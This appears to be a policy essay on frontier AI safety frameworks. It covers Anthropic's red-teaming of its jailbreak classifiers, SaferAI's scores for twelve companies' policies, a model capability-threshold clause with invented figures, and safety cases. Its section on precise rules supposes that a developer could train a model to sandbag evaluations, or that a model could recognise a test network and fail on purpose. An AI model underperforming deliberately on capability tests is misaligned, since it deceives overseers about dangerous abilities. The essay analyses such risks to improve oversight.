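This result is impressive, since the best submission from hundreds of people on each question is a reasonable stand-in for their collective ability. But the goal also covered chemical weapons, and Anthropic reported no comparison for those classifiers. The 24 pairs also contain only eight different questions. Even if those were a random sample, the usual 95% bound would still allow for people doing better on up to 31% of similar questions.

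Comparing only the best submissions also ignores variety. Suppose the participants find forty different jailbreaks and the system finds one that is better than any of them. The system wins, but if Anthropic fixes that one weakness, the participants' forty may still work. Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", and on 19 October it still planned to publish a fuller account.

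Meeting this goal shows that Anthropic has become better at attacking its classifiers, but the commitment to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections depends on how well the classifiers resist attack. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises protections "at least as rigorous" as those in place in February, but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Its policy promises "equally or more robust measures". An unchanged filter becomes less robust as attackers improve, so Anthropic could keep the Roadmap's promise while breaking the one in its policy.

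Anthropic could help settle the matter by running its new red-teaming system against the initial Constitutional Classifiers and the current ones, for 48 hours each. Anthropic may already have much of the evidence, because it has used the same system and questions to attack three generations of classifiers.

To make the doubled-pace threshold checkable, Anthropic would have to name an index of progress, specify how to estimate how much progress would have happened without AI's help, and decide how to treat an estimate whose uncertainty interval includes 2. If it wanted to keep acting on forecasts, it could record each one with a date and a range, and give the record to a reviewer. People could later check whether the forecast had been reasonable, even if Anthropic kept the details private.

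### How existing policies score

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, made the most detailed published assessment of these documents. They scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total:

- identifying risks;
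- analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds;
- treating risks with safeguards;
- governance, which includes audits and decision-making.

For each criterion, a policy received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero meant the policy did not mention the subject, and 50% meant it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

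| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The bottom row is perhaps more damning, because it shows that a company could score three times the median just by copying the best clauses the twelve had already written.

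The bottom row also suggests that the conditions involving risk analysis, such as measurable triggers, are the hardest of the eight to meet. Companies have written fairly good clauses on governance, which covers much of what reviewers and records need, but they have done much worse at analysing risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still need to invent methods for analysing risks from frontier AI.

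These scores measure the wording of the policies, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high or for a promise it later ignored. xAI, for instance, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

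Company rankings can change when assessors look beyond the written policy. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose policy relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' broader safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can evidently write a better policy than its rival and still do less for safety.

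### A model clause

The following clause meets all eight conditions for one threat, a model that can break into company networks without human help. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify them with a threat model.

1. The rule covers every model that anyone inside or outside the company uses for a purpose other than testing it. A model counts as new if the company trains it further, makes a smaller version or gives it new tools.
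2. Outside testers pick 100 simulated company networks at random from a sealed collection. The model gets one attempt to take over each, with its refusals removed and good tools available. The company reports the success rate with a 95% interval.
3. The cut-off is 20%. If the whole interval is below 20%, the model has not reached the threshold. Otherwise, the company treats the model as having reached it. The company may order one retest on 300 new networks, and the result of the retest then replaces the first.
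4. A model that the company treats as having reached the threshold needs a filter against hacking requests, for staff as well as customers. Ten outside experts attack the filter for two weeks. It passes if no single technique gets useful answers to more than 4 of 40 sealed requests, and if a check of the logs finds that it covered all the traffic it should have.
5. The company completes the first network test before anyone uses the model for other purposes, and any required filter must pass before such use begins. It publishes the results within 30 days.
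6. Before each test, the company gives the reviewer a dated record of the model, the tools, the scoring rules and the cut-off.
7. The reviewer can repeat any test on the model and publish its opinion without the company's approval.
8. If the company changes any part of this rule after it starts training a model, it publishes the verdict under both the old and new wording.

Now suppose the company trains two successors to its current model, B and C.

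| | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|
| Networks taken over | 9 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| 95% interval | 5% to 16% | 11% to 26% |
| Verdict | Below the threshold | Treated as having reached it |
| Result | No hacking filter required | Filter must pass its test before use |

In B, the company publishes the result, the reviewer can repeat the test, and staff and customers can use the model without the filter.

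C's success rate of 17% is also below the cut-off, so a rule based on the best estimate would have cleared it. But the clause requires the filter because the interval extends to 26%. In the first attack on the filter, the experts find a technique that gets useful answers to 13 of the 40 requests. After the company retrains the filter, a second team gets useful answers to only 3, so the company can release C.

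Meanwhile, the company orders the retest, in which C takes over 45 of 300 new networks, or 15%. The interval runs from 11.4% to 19.5%, so the company may remove the filter. The unclear first result caused some weeks of delay and annoyed some customers. The clause allows only one retest because a company could otherwise keep testing until a model passed by chance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would have about a 1-in-40 chance of passing one retest, but a better than 1-in-5 chance of passing at least one of ten.

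The company might instead have decided after the first test that its simulated networks were too easy, and raised the cut-off to 30%. Without a retest, C would then have been clearly below the threshold. The company could still make that change, but it would have to report that C had not passed under the old cut-off. Readers could then decide whether the timing looked suspicious.

The first test does not firmly establish that C is better at hacking than B, because a difference between 9 and 17 out of 100 could be luck. The company still has to treat them differently, which will sometimes happen with similar models under any fixed cut-off.

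### The case against precise rules

A developer that knows the test and its cut-off can aim for a score just below the cut-off. The developer might train a model to do badly on simulated networks without making it much worse at attacking real ones, or adjust a filter until it blocks only the kinds of request in the test. Sealed tasks make this harder, but staff can still learn what sort of task to expect. The model could also recognize a simulated network and fail on purpose.

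Rules can also go out of date. In 2023, Anthropic's testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation. The following year it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match what attackers would do, because it had found that new research could make a specific method outdated. An attacker's best technique might use far more or far less than 1% of compute.

A precise rule can make the evidence worse. Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late and said the extra time had produced better elicitation. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. That was reasonable, and the new six-month interval was still specific enough for outsiders to notice a delay. They could not have identified a late evaluation if Anthropic had replaced the deadline with a word like "regularly".

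Publishing a test can also help people who want to misuse the model. A detailed biological evaluation might show which steps novices find hardest, and a description of a filter might help someone get past it. Anthropic redacts parts of its Roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. A developer can avoid much of this risk by giving the details to a reviewer and publishing only the general method and the result. The public then has to trust the reviewer, but the developer can't change the test without the reviewer knowing.

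The most serious objection is that a developer can precisely measure the wrong thing. Successor B easily passes the model clause, with a success rate of 9%, but a criminal who used it to attack ten similar networks would have about a 61% chance of getting into at least one. The clause measures the success rate per network, while the public cares about how many networks attackers get into. Lowering the cut-off would help, but somebody would still have to estimate how many attempts attackers will probably make.

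Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same weakness. It is easy to check, but Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If he was right, Anthropic could keep its promise and still wait less than a quarter of the time needed.

These objections apply mainly to the choice of test and cut-off, for both capabilities and safeguards. They are much weaker against the other conditions. Keeping records at the time does not encourage training to the test, and a rule that covers internal models need not reveal anything sensitive. A developer can therefore doubt that any fixed score would measure the danger and still accept most of the conditions.

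### A safety case instead of a cut-off

With a safety case, a developer can avoid the problems of a fixed cut-off, because reviewers decide whether its argument is good enough. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument, and the developer of successor C could use any of them:

- C lacks the ability to do serious damage;
- C has the ability, but the filter and other controls prevent harm;
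- C is unlikely to attempt a harmful action.

Reviewers could also consider facts that the model clause leaves out. If they found that a criminal could attack an alarming number of networks with B, they could require a filter even though B scored below 20%. They could also approve C for a group of security researchers while refusing a general release. This flexibility makes Anthropic's preference for strong arguments over fixed lists reasonable, especially for misalignment, where no single score comes close to describing the risk.

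No test result settles whether a safety case is right. A developer whose model has a 17% success rate can argue that the simulated networks were easier than real ones, and might have argued the same at 40%. A developer relying on a safety case should therefore record in advance which results would defeat its argument.

A developer also needs to specify which models a safety case covers. Anthropic notes that a developer might provide a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This would save work, but the developer would have to define which changes put a successor outside the category. Otherwise, it could keep using an argument based on the models' limited abilities after those abilities had grown.

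A safety case can replace only the fixed trigger and cut-off in the list. Safeguards still need tests, because an argument that the filter prevents harm is only as good as the evidence that the filter works. The policy also still needs deadlines, dated records, and stated uncertainty for the measurements in the argument. If the developer changes its standard for a strong argument, it should report whether the current argument would have met the old standard.

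The rule for unclear results must also cover whether a model stays on hold when reviewers disagree with the developer or with one another. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer can criticize the developer's argument but cannot stop the release. Anthropic's executives decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

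A reviewer therefore needs more authority over a safety case than over a fixed rule. A reviewer who can see the evidence and publish the score can show that a company broke a precise rule. But when a policy requires a strong argument, the company can reply that it finds its argument stronger than the reviewer does. The legislation Amodei has called for would address this. As Mathur describes it, government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

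Until such a law exists, a developer could combine the two methods by using a fixed test to decide when a full safety case is due and having reviewers judge the case. An imperfect test would then do less damage, because a score below the cut-off would not have to count as proof of safety. C's first result would automatically trigger a review. B would still not be reviewed unless the reviewers could also choose to examine a model that had passed.
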